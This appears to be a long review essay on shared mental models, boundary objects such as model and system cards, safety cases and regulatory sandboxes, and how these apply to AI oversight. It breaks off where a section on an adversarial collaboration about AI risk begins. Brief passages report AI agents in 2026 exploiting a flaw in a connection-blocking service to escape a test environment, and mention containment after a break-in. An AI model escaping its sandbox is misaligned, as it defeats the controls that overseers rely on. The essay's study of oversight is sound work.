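Psychologists who study teams have measured how the similarity of members' knowledge, which they call a shared mental model, relates to team performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combined 231 correlations from 65 studies of 3,738 teams. They found a correlation of 0.38 between performance and team cognition, which covers the similarity and accuracy of members' knowledge and how well members know who knows what. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

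DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) also examined similarity alone in 23 studies, in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) repeated the larger analysis with nearly twice as many studies in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*. In *Conditioning team cognition*, Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021) used 107 studies of 7,778 teams to find out which kinds of team benefit most.

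| Analysis | What it compared with performance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, 65 studies | All team cognition | 0.38 |
| 2010, 65 studies | Similarity of knowledge | 0.30 |
| 2010, 65 studies | Accuracy of knowledge | 0.34 |
| 2010, 65 studies | Knowing who knows what | 0.44 |
| 2010, 23 studies | Similarity of knowledge | 0.33 |
| 2017, 128 studies | All team cognition | 0.35 |
| 2017, 128 studies | Similar or accurate knowledge | 0.39 |
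| 2017, 128 studies | Knowing who knows what | 0.29 |
| 2021, 107 studies | All team cognition | 0.35 |

A correlation of 0.33 is noticeable but leaves much of the variation in team performance unexplained. If similarity and performance both follow a bell curve, about 61% of teams with above-average similarity would perform better than average, compared with 39% of the other teams. The later analyses largely reuse the studies in the first, so the close agreement among the four is weaker evidence than it seems.

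Shared knowledge also predicts team performance beyond what cohesion and the way members work together explain. Those two factors explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. But correlations cannot show which came first. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus say that how a team thinks and how it works together influence each other, so teams that work well together may come to agree as a result.

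The link was stronger when people such as supervisors judged a team's performance (0.44) than when researchers used an objective measure such as a simulation score (0.31). The researchers had predicted this, partly because a judge may notice how well team members understand one another and rate them higher for it. Similarly, a developer and a regulator who understand each other well could easily both call an inspection a success, even if it missed the worst fault.

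The results also depend on how researchers measure similarity. Besides performance, the analysis of 23 studies looked at how teams worked together, such as how well they planned and coordinated. Studies that used questionnaires or rating scales found essentially no link between similarity and teamwork (−0.05). Methods that capture how people connect concepts gave positive results, but the highest (0.31) came from only three studies. Ratings like the invented ones above might therefore miss the part of a mental model that helps people coordinate.

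Similarity did not always go with working well together, either. The average correlation was 0.22, but DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimated that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.06 and 0.50, so similarity may not help at all in some settings. The corresponding range for performance was 0.22 to 0.44.

### Which teams benefit most

Developers, evaluators and regulators mostly work in different places, and shared knowledge seems to matter less for dispersed teams. Niler and colleagues had predicted the opposite, reasoning that people who can't see one another have to rely more on a common understanding. But they found a correlation of 0.35 for teams in one place and 0.27 for dispersed teams. The correlation was 0.36 for teams that worked mostly at the same time and 0.22 for the rest.

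These differences remained after the researchers allowed for the kind of team cognition each study measured. But only three studies covered fully dispersed teams and only six covered teams that worked at different times, so more research could change the figures considerably.

Teams that relied heavily on outsiders had a higher correlation (0.41) than those that did not (0.32), though this difference did not clearly hold up under the same check. The studies measured agreement among the members of a team, not between the team and the outsiders, so the difference is not evidence that a developer and its regulator would benefit from thinking alike. Members of a safety team could agree on everything and still misunderstand the regulator they report to.

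A better argument for shared understanding in oversight is that its link to performance depends on the type of work. In the 2010 analysis of 65 studies, similar or accurate knowledge correlated with performance at 0.25 in action teams, such as military combat teams, 0.40 in teams that mainly make decisions, and 0.52 in project teams, such as engineering groups. The researchers had expected action teams to benefit most. Deciding whether to release a model is closer to the work of decision-making and project teams.

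### Agreement and accuracy

People can agree completely and still be wrong. In the 2010 analysis, accuracy correlated slightly more strongly with performance than similarity did, but the margins of error overlap so much that the difference could be chance. Accuracy and similarity are also hard to separate, because people who all know the right answer necessarily agree. A team that shares a mistake would score well on similarity and badly on accuracy, but the averages do not show how such teams performed.

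These teams matter most for AI oversight. Most of the people who relied on OpenAI's test environment in June 2026 seem to have believed that it was isolated, so their mental models matched on that point. If even more of them had believed it, the problem would have been harder to notice.

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of team members' mental models by comparing them with an expert's. This works for a flight simulator, which experts know how to fly, but less well for the newest AI models, because even the experts who test them disagree about why the models behave as they do. A researcher would have to decide whose view counts as correct. The developer knows most about its own model, but if its view were the standard, an evaluator who noticed something the developer had missed would be scored as less accurate.

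Alternatively, people may not need the same knowledge as long as they know whom to ask. The FAA's certification engineers did not need to know everything the flight testers knew about the 737 MAX, but knowing to ask them about changes to MCAS would have helped a great deal.

The evidence is unstable on whether team performance correlates more strongly with knowing who knows what or with having similar or accurate knowledge. In 2010, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.32, respectively. When Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues added newer studies, the order reversed, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.39. The size of their sample is also unclear, since their text gives 4,943 teams and their results table gives 7,775. It would be unwise to choose between the two approaches based on these figures.

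### Why a regulator and a firm are not a team

The analysis of 23 studies included only groups whose members had to cooperate to reach a common goal. A regulator and a developer may both want safe models, but the developer also wants to release its model soon, and part of the regulator's job is to refuse the release when necessary.

This changes the effect of mutual understanding. Some of the studies used battle simulations, in which everyone in a tank crew gains if the driver can anticipate the gunner's actions. But a company that can anticipate exactly what an inspector will check might prepare for those checks and neglect everything else. The inspector would benefit from understanding the company, but might not benefit from being understood equally well.

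Performance also means something different for a regulator than for the teams in these studies. The teams received simulation scores or ratings from supervisors, often soon after they finished, and a wrong shared belief about a simulator would probably lower a team's score. A regulator does well if it finds the serious faults, but a missed fault may go unnoticed for years. A regulator and a developer who share a wrong belief about a model may therefore go on believing that they are doing well.

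The findings on teams apply better to people who share a goal. OpenAI's security responders and safety researchers work for one company and both wanted to contain the agents, so they resemble the teams in the studies. So do the FAA's flight testers and certification engineers, and to some extent an outside evaluator and the official who reads their report.

### What independent reviewers can catch

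A second reviewer is useful only if they notice faults the first one misses. Two people who learned the same methods from the same teachers may search the same places and overlook the same things, however careful they are.

Regulators can come to think too much like the companies they oversee, even without bribes or job offers, because they learn about a technology from the companies' documents and staff, hire people from the industry and spend much of their working lives talking to people who work in it. Scholars of regulation call this cognitive or cultural capture. An honest official may end up asking only the questions that the industry considers sensible. For example, an FAA engineer who accepted Boeing's assumption that pilots could cope with an MCAS malfunction would have had little reason to study the software closely.

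The industry's view can also be more accurate. In interviews by Field and colleagues in 2025, researchers at AI companies expected faster progress than academics did, and progress so far has been closer to what the company researchers expected. An official who refused to learn from them would have stayed independent but been badly informed about the pace of progress.

Some invented numbers help to weigh these considerations. Suppose a developer's safety team and a regulator each review a system, and each misses a share m of its faults. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The share of faults that both of them miss is then:

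m² + ρm(1 − m)

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. The second is the extra overlap that arises because the same faults tend to be hard for both reviewers to catch.

Suppose a safety team and a regulator each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%. Out of 100 faults, the safety team misses 20 in either case. A regulator with independent misses would catch 16 of those 20, while one with correlated misses would catch only 8. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal the correlation, because each still misses 20% of faults.

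Now suppose the independent reviewers have such different frames that a quarter of what each one finds is lost through misunderstanding. Perhaps the people who receive the reports file some findings under the wrong heading or don't realise how serious they are. Each reviewer finds 80% of the faults, but only 60% get through, so each in effect misses 40%, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of faults escape both.

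A shared frame might prevent all of this loss, but it could also make the reviewers more likely to miss the same faults. At a correlation of 0.5, 12% of faults would escape, compared with 16% when the reviewers misunderstand each other. At 0.75, the shared frame would bring no improvement, since 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 16% would escape. Above 0.75, more faults would escape with the shared frame than without it. The break-even point depends heavily on how many faults escape because of misunderstanding.

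| Share of each reviewer's findings lost to misunderstanding | Faults that escape both independent reviewers | A shared frame helps if ρ stays below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.8% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 7.8% | 0.24 |
| 25% | 16% | 0.75 |
| 33% | 21.8% | It always helps |

If two reviewers lose only a few findings to misunderstanding, almost any increase in their shared blind spots would outweigh the benefit of removing it. If they lose a third of their findings, removing the misunderstanding would help even if it left them with identical blind spots, because together they would miss only 20%, the same as one reviewer.

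The calculation assumes that misunderstandings of the two reports are independent, so the second report can make up for a loss from the first. If one official reads both reports and misunderstands the same quarter of the faults in each, the second report cannot make up for those losses. The reviewers together find 96% of the faults, the official loses a quarter of these, and 28% escape. In that case, a shared frame would help even if it made the reviewers miss the same faults. It therefore makes sense to deal first with misunderstandings at any point that all the findings must pass through.

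The calculation also assumes that a shared frame does not make either reviewer better at finding faults. It might, since a regulator can learn from a developer where faults tend to occur. If both reviewers cut their miss rate from 20% to 15% but their misses had a correlation of 0.5, 8.6% of faults would escape. That is better than the 16% that escape when misunderstanding loses a quarter of the findings, but worse than the 4% that escape two independent reviewers who each miss 20% of faults and clearly report the ones they find.

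Reviewers can aim for that last combination by agreeing on how to report findings while deciding separately where to look. For example, an evaluator could choose tests before seeing the developer's results, then describe the findings in terms that the developer and the regulator both use.

Some overlap would remain, because some faults are hard for anyone to find. An organisation could estimate ρ by planting known faults in a test system and recording which ones each reviewer missed. If two reviewers each missed 20 out of 100 faults, including 12 that both missed, ρ would be 0.5.

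## Shared documents and test settings as boundary objects

Reviewers who look for faults separately still need a common way to report them. Sociologists studying how groups share specimens, drawings and forms found that people can cooperate through a shared object without first agreeing on what it means.

### A museum whose contributors wanted different things

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Annie Alexander, an heiress and amateur collector, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for it. Its first director, the zoologist Joseph Grinnell, wanted to show how changes in the environment drive evolution, so he needed detailed records of which animals lived where over many years.

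The people who helped him all contributed to one collection, but few of them cared about the theory. Alexander wanted a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared. Amateur naturalists enjoyed the expeditions and hoped that scientists would take their conservation work seriously. Trappers wanted money, and the university's administrators wanted prestige and funding.

Star and Griesemer called the specimens, field notes and maps boundary objects. A boundary object must be flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all to recognise it as the same thing. A labelled bird could remind a collector of a good expedition and give Grinnell one more point on a map of the species' range. Groups define such an object loosely when they share it and more strictly in their own work.

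Grinnell needed consistency as well as flexibility to get usable data, so he gave collectors a standard form and exact instructions for preserving an animal and recording where and when they had caught it. They could follow these without knowing any evolutionary theory. Star and Griesemer argue that the groups found common ground because Grinnell standardised how people worked without trying to change their reasons for doing the work. He had to limit what he asked of the collectors, who were also camping in the wilderness and bargaining with farmers.

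The study describes four types of boundary object, and each has a plausible equivalent in AI oversight.

| Type | Example from the museum | Possible equivalent in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Repository, from which people take what they need | The indexed collection of specimens | A public database of test results |
| Ideal type, a simplified description that fits no single case exactly | The concept of a species | A description of a typical attacker |
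| Coincident boundaries, with one outline and different contents | Maps of California, showing campsites for collectors and ecological zones for biologists | The name of a model |
| Standardised form | The form for each captured animal | A template for a system card |

A model's name works less well as a boundary object than the outline of California did for collectors and biologists. They drew different things inside the state's border but agreed on where the border was. Engineers and officials may disagree about whether a safety filter is part of the model, so they can use the same name to refer to different things.

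The museum's arrangements worked worst with people who had no reason to follow the rules. In one letter, Alexander reported two broken skulls and complained that it was almost impossible to persuade a trapper not to hit an animal on the head. A broken skull did not matter to someone who saw the animal as a skin to sell. The museum mostly handled such differences with payments and trades.

This is one history of a successful museum, and Star and Griesemer acknowledge that it covers the director and sponsor much more fully than the collectors. Most participants also wanted to preserve California's nature, and none of them had the job of stopping the others, which a regulator sometimes has.

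Later researchers have often used the term for anything that two groups interpret differently. Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, argued that the concept is not useful at every scale, and objected that these researchers had focused on flexibility and neglected the working arrangements around the object. By this standard, a system card that an engineer and an official understand differently is a boundary object only if they also get some work done with it.

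### When sending the document is not enough

*Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (Carlile, 2004) distinguished three kinds of boundary between groups. At a syntactic boundary, people share a vocabulary and only have to pass on information. At a semantic boundary, the same information means different things to them, so someone has to translate. At a pragmatic boundary, their interests conflict, and someone has to change what they do.

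One test setting can involve all three. Suppose an evaluator has capped a model's answers at 2,000 words. An engineer at the developer needs only the number, but an official also needs to know that a low cap can make a capable model look weak. If the evaluator then asks to repeat the test with a higher cap, and the developer plans to release the model on Friday, explaining the cap again will not help. The developer must either delay the release or go ahead with weaker evidence.

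Carlile's earlier study, *A pragmatic view of knowledge and boundaries*, followed four departments that depended on one another to make a high-volume product. People's knowledge was tied to their own department's work, and they had a stake in that knowledge. The study describes a boundary object as a way to represent, learn about and transform this knowledge. A drawing that everyone can amend could do all three, whereas a finished report that only its author can change is much less useful when the departments need to settle a conflict.

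A boundary object can also fail because it worked well in the past. Carlile chose to study innovation because it shows how relying on earlier knowledge can do harm. In AI, a form designed for chatbots may have no field for communication between agents, and the person filling it in may not notice the omission.

*Sharing Meaning Across Occupational Communities*, Bechky's study of a production floor, found that engineers, technicians and assemblers misunderstood one another because they differed in their language, where they worked and how they thought of the product. They overcame these misunderstandings by creating common ground, which changed how they understood the product and the production process. An engineer might, for instance, think of a machine as a set of drawings, while an assembler thinks of the object on the bench. More detail in the drawing may not help the assembler, but looking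 at the machine together might. Similarly, an official who knows AI only as a chatbot might learn more from watching an agent run programs than from reading another page about it.

### Model cards and system cards

Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019 as structured documents that describe a model's purpose, its performance and the ethical concerns it raises. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) calls them boundary objects between the developers who write them and the users who read them. Those users are often developers too, so an official may be reading a card that one developer wrote for another.

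A system card also covers the product around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, compares a model to an engine that cannot go anywhere without the rest of the car. The paper found that companies use the term "system card" for quite different documents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards report safety tests of advanced models, while Meta has published 22 that explain to general readers how AI works in Facebook and Instagram, including how it ranks what users see.

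Model cards work well for sharing technical information between developers. Puhlfürß and colleagues compiled 43 ethical requirements from guidelines and other sources and checked ten model cards for them. All ten gave information on the quality of the data, training or results, but none explained how the developer protected the model against outside threats. Five of the cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, so the omission is not confined to careless developers. However, the sample was small, and one researcher did most of the final coding.

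Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, analysed the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Of these 500 models, 498 had a model card and 376 had what the researchers call safety-specific fields. The researchers identified these fields by keyword search, so a card with only a general warning about harmful content could count among the 376. They found that such warnings often leave out how the developer tested the model and what went wrong.

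Cards also tend to omit a model's ancestry. A developer may train a new model on text that an older one wrote, and the new model can pick up the older one's behavior, including which requests it refuses. Someone aware of a fault in the older model may not know to check the new one for it if the card doesn't mention the connection.

Companies write the cards for their own models, so they have an incentive to use the cards as marketing. The cards' contents are partly consistent with this. Puhlfürß and colleagues found that developers emphasise capabilities and reliability but overlook fairness, explainability and users' autonomy. In earlier interviews, an employee of one developer said that companies leave out environmental impacts to avoid looking bad.

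There are also reasons to doubt that cards are mainly advertisements. OpenAI listed the Critical cybersecurity rating first in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, which is unlikely to reassure customers, although a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also evidence that it is very capable. Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related terms a card contained, while the developer's identity mattered much more. If thorough safety documentation attracted users, popular models would probably have more of it. These results suggest that each developer's habits shape the safety information in its cards more than sales do, although the study did not test whether companies exaggerate performance.

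Chae and colleagues mainly object that a card can inform people but cannot set rules or settle who is responsible after someone else modifies the model. Developers can list forbidden uses in an acceptable use policy, but the researchers counted such policies for only 106 of the 500 models. A licence can also undercut such a policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 96 of the 500, but it released most of them under the Apache licence, which gives users broad rights to use and modify them. The cards do not mention the policy, so a company could read the card and comply with the licence without learning that Alibaba objects to how it is using the model.

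One reply to this criticism is that a card is meant to inform people, not to bind them as a contract would. Chae and colleagues largely agree. They would keep the card for information, with more on safety and ancestry, and add a standard use policy and a licence written for AI models. In Carlile's terms, a clearer card can translate between a developer and a user, but if their interests conflict, they need terms that bind them both.

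Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a system card that the developer keeps up to date, with a permanent identifier for each safety hazard the developer has fixed, like those security researchers give to software flaws. An official could then check whether a fix applies to the version in use. If the developer reports its changes, this would help with approvals that rest on outdated descriptions, as the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX did. Red Hat has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells software to businesses that have to manage such risks.

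### One missing setting in two versions

Staufer and colleagues propose an audit card, in which evaluators would record the context that a score leaves out, such as who ran the test, what access they had and who paid them. The same information could go into a system card instead of a separate document. Evaluators may withhold confidential details and describe their staff only as a group. These concessions make sense, but they could remove the details about evaluators that officials rely on most.

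An audit card also measures candour rather than quality. When Staufer and colleagues scored existing reports, a report could get full marks for its account of the review process even if there had been no review, as long as its writers disclosed and justified this. An official who saw only the mark could easily think the review had been excellent.

Software assembles Evaluation Cards, the reporting tool built by Reuel and colleagues, from existing databases, and readers can view each card in two modes that draw on the same record. Research mode gives technical details for engineers and researchers. Summary mode, the default, gives plain-language statements for regulators and other non-technical readers.

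Of 213 published results for GPT-5, 202 were missing the temperature setting, the cap on answer length or both. If the cap is missing from a result, an engineer using research mode sees the name of the missing setting and can ask the tester for it or repeat the test with several caps. An official using summary mode sees the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

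The sentence is easy to read but misstates the fact. Prompting a model usually means giving it instructions, not capping length. The warning would appear even if the tester had published every word of the instructions. An official might conclude from it that nobody knows what questions the model answered.

The summary also omits whether the score might be too high or too low, which matters a lot to an official worried about dangerous abilities. A better version might be, "The tester did not report how long the model's answers could be. If the limit was low, the model may be more capable than this score suggests." Whoever writes that has to know what the setting does and what the official is deciding, and a stock sentence used for every missing setting cannot take account of either.

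The two modes still have an advantage over two separate documents, because an official who doubts the summary can switch to research mode to see what it leaves out, or ask an engineer to look at the same record.

### Safety cases

A card lists results and usually leaves readers to work out what follows from them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer or operator normally writes it for a regulator or an internal reviewer to challenge. It starts with a claim, breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

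For OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026, the main claim might have been that the agents could not reach the internet. One supporting claim would be that all their traffic went through a service that blocked outside connections, with a test of that service as evidence. A reviewer might then have noticed, before the agents exploited a flaw in the service, that the argument depended on it having no unknown flaws.

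A safety case can give other groups the reasoning that a table of scores would omit. It can also leave out the writer's doubts, because the format rewards a complete argument for the conclusion the writer wants. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that it had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. They had treated preparing the safety case as paperwork. Writing down the argument did not expose the assumption, because hardly anyone was looking for a reason to reject it.

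### Room to negotiate what a law means

Anyone writing a card or a safety case needs to know what to show, but AI laws often use terms, such as "human oversight", that have no agreed test yet. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) argues that some of this uncertainty is useful because it leaves room to work out what the terms should mean.

They draw on Lee's 2007 distinction between boundary objects and boundary negotiating artefacts. Collectors and biologists could both recognise the museum's birds by their visible features, whatever they thought about evolution. "Sufficient human oversight" has no such features, so groups first have to work out a shared meaning. The drafts, tables and prototypes they use to do so are boundary negotiating artefacts.

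The argument's example is the EU AI Act. Lawmakers wrote broad duties because they could not foresee every AI system. Companies have to turn those duties into designs and tests, and in the process they learn which interpretations work. Regulators and standards bodies can collect this experience and pass it to the European Commission, which can adjust the rules. The "bathtub" in the paper's title is a diagram associated with the sociologist James Coleman, in which influence runs down from society to individuals and their responses run back up.

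Deckenbrunnen and colleagues fear that fixing detailed standards too early would interrupt this process. Companies would tick boxes instead of asking what the law is for, and a new kind of AI system would soon require another standard. They accept that uncertainty has drawbacks, citing surveys that link it to hesitant investment and uneven preparation. They regard legal certainty as the long-term aim and do not want lawmakers to be vague on purpose.

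Their argument gives good reasons not to treat early rules as final, but is less convincing about the value of vagueness. A precise rule with a fixed date for revision would also produce evidence, because companies and regulators would discover where it failed. Officials can learn from a vague rule only if they see how companies interpret it. Under New York's hiring law they learned very little, because the city saw few of the choices that employers and auditors made.

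A regulatory sandbox could let them do that. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests a system under a regulator's supervision, and the AI Act requires every member state to set one up. Suppose a small firm enters a sandbox with software that ranks job applicants. The firm says people oversee the software because a recruiter can overrule any ranking. The regulator asks how often recruiters do so, and the firm finds they almost never do. It changes the software so that recruiters must record their own assessment before they see the ranking, then tests it again. The firm and the regulator now have a more specific idea of oversight than either started with.

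At the end, the firm and the regulator jointly write an exit report that other companies and authorities can use. The report gives an interpretation of the law and the evidence behind it, but it could easily leave out the options they rejected, the points on which one side gave way and anything the firm considers a trade secret. A reader might then mistake a compromise over one product for a general rule.

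Deckenbrunnen and colleagues identified three features common to two proposals for software to support sandboxes: a shared, machine-readable record of the requirements and tests, a view of that record for each group, and results from each round that people can trace and reuse. In one of the proposals, the Sandbox Configurator, the groups enter their requirements in a formal language that its designers call "a contract between stakeholders". Two of the five people who wrote the paper also helped design the Configurator, so they are not neutral judges of it.

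Separate views could introduce the kind of mistranslation found in the summary mode of Evaluation Cards. The paper also suggests that a shared meaning has become stable once the record changes little between rounds, but this could also happen because the regulator ran out of time or could not argue with better-informed engineers. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues themselves warn that companies with more expertise can steer the interpretation towards what is feasible or good for the market. Recording who proposed each change and who objected would make such steering easier to detect.

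Getting companies to participate is another difficulty. The paper cites research that found they have little incentive to join. If most of the firms that volunteer are confident of passing, regulators will learn less about the products that worry them most.

### Evidence that these objects change decisions

The museum's forms have the best record of changing what people did. Collectors wrote down details they did not need themselves, which Grinnell then used in his research. But Star and Griesemer had no similar museum without such forms for comparison.

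The studies of model cards and system cards by Puhlfürß and colleagues and by Chae and colleagues examined what the documents contain, not how readers used them. A system card can also appear too late for outside readers to influence a release, as when OpenAI published its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra on the day it released the model. Drafting such a document might change minds inside a company, but neither study followed anyone through the process. OpenAI cited poor results on alignment tests when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is evidence that test results can change a decision whether or not they appear on a card.

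People who tried Evaluation Cards liked them. One policy participant told Reuel and colleagues that the cards saved a "huge" amount of time, and another preferred them to other ways of reviewing results. The researchers still plan a systematic usability study, and they do not report that the cards changed anyone's decisions. Audit cards, Red Hat's system card and the safety card from Chae and colleagues are proposals.

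Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report no results from a sandbox either. The closest evidence they cite comes from workshops. In one project, more than fifty companies tried out requirements from the proposed AI Act and identified some that were unclear or impractical. In another, companies, civil society groups and technical experts drafted documents to show compliance with the rules on human oversight. The participants found the vague wording a problem but valued the freedom to bring in several points of view. Both projects let participants negotiate meaning, and the first also produced recommendations for lawmakers, though these do not change the rules by themselves.

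In Britain's nuclear industry, a safety case can determine whether a project goes ahead because the law lets the regulator refuse permission without an adequate one. A voluntary AI safety case would not have that influence, even if it used the same format.

Researchers could test whether a card's wording affects regulatory decisions by giving officials the same test result and asking whether they would require further testing. Half would see the stock sentence about prompting, and the other half would see the explanation of how a low cap could hide a model's abilities. If both groups required further testing equally often, the clearer wording would have made the card easier to understand without changing what officials did.

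## Changing how a group understands a technology

An official who gets a clearer card may still interpret it through the same assumptions. Reframing, a change in the assumptions (or frames) a group uses to understand a technology, is harder to achieve than a better document and harder to observe. Researchers have to know what people believed before and after the change, and people remember their earlier views poorly. Only two of the eight early studies that Davidson and Pai reviewed followed frames while they were changing.

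### Beliefs and attention

One of the two is Davidson's 2002 study of the sales system project at an insurance company. Davidson used interviews, project documents and long-term observation to trace the project through eight rounds of deciding what the system should do. People's assumptions fell into four subjects: how to run IT projects, what the technology could do, what it was worth to the business and how it would change daily work.

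Davidson found that people's attention moved between these subjects, while their beliefs about each one changed much less. Reorganisations, outside events and changes in the technology triggered these shifts in attention. For example, the project's leaders alternated between wanting to do "big things" with IT and planning "quick hits", small projects that would produce results soon. Young, Mathiassen and Davidson (2016), in *Inconsistent and Incongruent Frames During IT-enabled Change*, interpret this as an inconsistency within the group's frame, which slowed the project and confused everyone else involved.

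Attention also explains why the difference between developers and users over daily work stayed hidden until people began using the system and so had a reason to care about it.

An AI incident could have the same limited effect. After the break-in at Hugging Face, staff at an AI company might talk about containment for months while still assuming a test environment is secure unless an alert shows otherwise. Once a new product drew their attention, they could easily go back to running tests as before.

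The insurance company's groups did not reach agreement during the project, because each shift of attention disrupted their understanding of what the system was for. Some people had what Davidson calls interpretive power, meaning that others based their understanding of the technology on theirs, but this power had limits. Davidson warns against frames that are too stable, since they can keep people committed to a failing project despite the evidence.

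### When one group wins the others over

Lin and Cornford studied a financial institution that was about to replace its email system. The computer staff, users and managers had different views of the problem and what a new system should do. Lin and Cornford describe how one group brought another's frame closer to its own, a process they call translation. For instance, a user who only wanted messages to arrive faster might end up asking for the program that the computer staff preferred.

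Davidson and Pai write in one passage that a group in this case "manipulated" another's frames to win support for the technology it had chosen. In another, they use the case to illustrate how groups can recognise and adjust their expectations early in a project. Both descriptions could be true of the same meetings, and checking only whether the groups agreed at the end would not show which is more accurate.

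Later studies often found that one group prevailed. In *Implications of dominant technological frames over a longitudinal period* (2012), Olesen found that senior administrators' frames dominated an organisation for years and limited its search for new systems. Azad and Faraj (2008) examined a project that several groups could influence. According to Young and colleagues, those groups adapted their views until they reached a "truce frame", enough agreement to put the system into use. These cases suggest that compromise is more likely when no group can impose its view, but a handful of case studies cannot establish a rule.

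Beliefs can also change during a project. Rose and Kræmmergaard, in *Dominant Technological Discourses in Action*, followed a large Danish manufacturer as it installed software to run its main business processes. Many participants first saw the installation as an ordinary IT project, but most later saw it as a programme to change the organisation.

Experience with a technology can also lead people who agreed about it to disagree. Mazmanian (2013) studied two groups of employees who had similar views of mobile technology when they got it. One group came to see it as a stressful intrusion into their own time, while the other felt that it freed up their time. Developers and regulators who agree about AI agents today could come to disagree if the developers mostly see agents finish work and the regulators mostly see complaints.

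### How views converged at a phone company

Young and colleagues give the most detailed account of groups coming to agree. For 30 months they worked with VoiceTech, a company that sold phone services to small businesses, while it replaced the software that tracked its sales representatives. They observed and advised the company, held nine workshops and conducted 32 interviews.

Marketing executives wanted the software to provide better sales leads and live data from the field. The sales representatives saw it as a way to control them. They had some grounds for this, since one sales manager valued the existing reports because "reps can't lie". The executives also wanted an ambitious system but did not want to pay for one. The chief marketing officer told the researchers, "We're cheap, and I don't know any other way to say it."

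The director of sales operations and a marketing analyst ran the change. At first they accepted whatever the IT department offered, which was a copy of the old system on new software. During the workshops they worked out what mobile access could do for representatives and began to push for it. Resolving the contradiction in their own thinking thus exposed a disagreement with the IT department, which still wanted a straight copy. A regulator that sorts out its own assumptions about AI may similarly find that it disagrees with developers more than it had realised.

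In July 2006 VoiceTech gave BlackBerry phones to some of its productive representatives, although the researchers thought the weakest ones would benefit most. Later that year the two employees toured the company's offices to train representatives and hear their complaints. After the tours and some improvements to the software, 93% of representatives updated their appointments in the software daily and nearly all recorded their sales there. About 40% still did not enter their daily cold calls.

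These figures are weaker evidence of reframing than they seem. VoiceTech managed its sales staff strictly, and managers strongly encouraged them to use the software, so a representative could update it every day and still think of it as surveillance. The missing cold calls fit that explanation, because managers could easily judge effort by counting calls. The representatives' suggestions are better evidence that their views had changed, because nobody had to propose improvements to keep their job. For instance, they asked for a tool that would show existing customers nearby so that representatives would not visit those customers again.

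The representatives and the two employees influenced each other, and the employees used these suggestions to develop the software. The executives' frame changed more slowly. They became more willing to pay as they learned what the system required, but they reconsidered the budget when members of the company's board asked why representatives had no laptops. Young and colleagues conclude that the groups' frames converged, but the researchers were partly judging the results of their own advice and had no similar company without workshops or tours for comparison.

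### Europe's expectations of AI

Governments can promote a frame on a much larger scale. Between 2018 and 2020, before the AI Act, the European Commission and its expert group published five documents on responsible AI, meaning AI that people develop and use in line with ethical and social norms. The documents share the expectations that trust is the foundation of responsible AI, that ethics and competitiveness support each other, that Europe should follow an approach based on its own values, and that Europe can lead the world in responsible AI. In a 2019 paper, the Commission called ethical AI "a win-win proposition" because it would protect rights and help European companies sell their products.

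Researchers then interviewed 15 developers, academics, consultants and other specialists, most of them in Europe, and compared their views with the documents. They found five kinds of response.

| Response | What the person does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing | Repeats the expectation | Trust and responsibility go together |
| Translating | Works out what it would require in practice | A professional body should oversee the ethics of AI auditors |
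| Extending | Adds a new idea to it | Organisers on each continent should work together |
| Scrutinising | Questions whether it makes sense | Some groups have never trusted their governments |
| Rooting | Confronts it with practical obstacles | Companies always want to hear the business case |

Someone who translates an expectation accepts it and asks how to carry it out, while someone who roots it asks whether it would work in actual companies. The interviewees often simply repeated the expectation about trust, but none did so with the claim that Europe would lead the world. One pointed out that an EU fund for civil society groups working on hard AI problems had only €2 million, while Canada had invested billions in AI.

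The interviews lasted about an hour each, and the interviewers did not bring up the documents' expectations. The interviews therefore show how the specialists' views compared with the EU's, but not whether either side had changed the other's views. The Commission also had more power than the specialists, since it was preparing a law and they were giving opinions.

Self-interest may explain some of the agreement. One interviewee who worked in AI auditing expected "a huge market" once the rules became law, and so had a reason to welcome them regardless of any beliefs about trust. Another said companies were treating responsible AI purely as compliance. Such a company might meet every requirement of the AI Act without sharing any of the expectations behind it.

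### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion changes minds when neither side can give the other orders. It used adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with clashing models jointly design tests of their competing predictions (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*). In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger.

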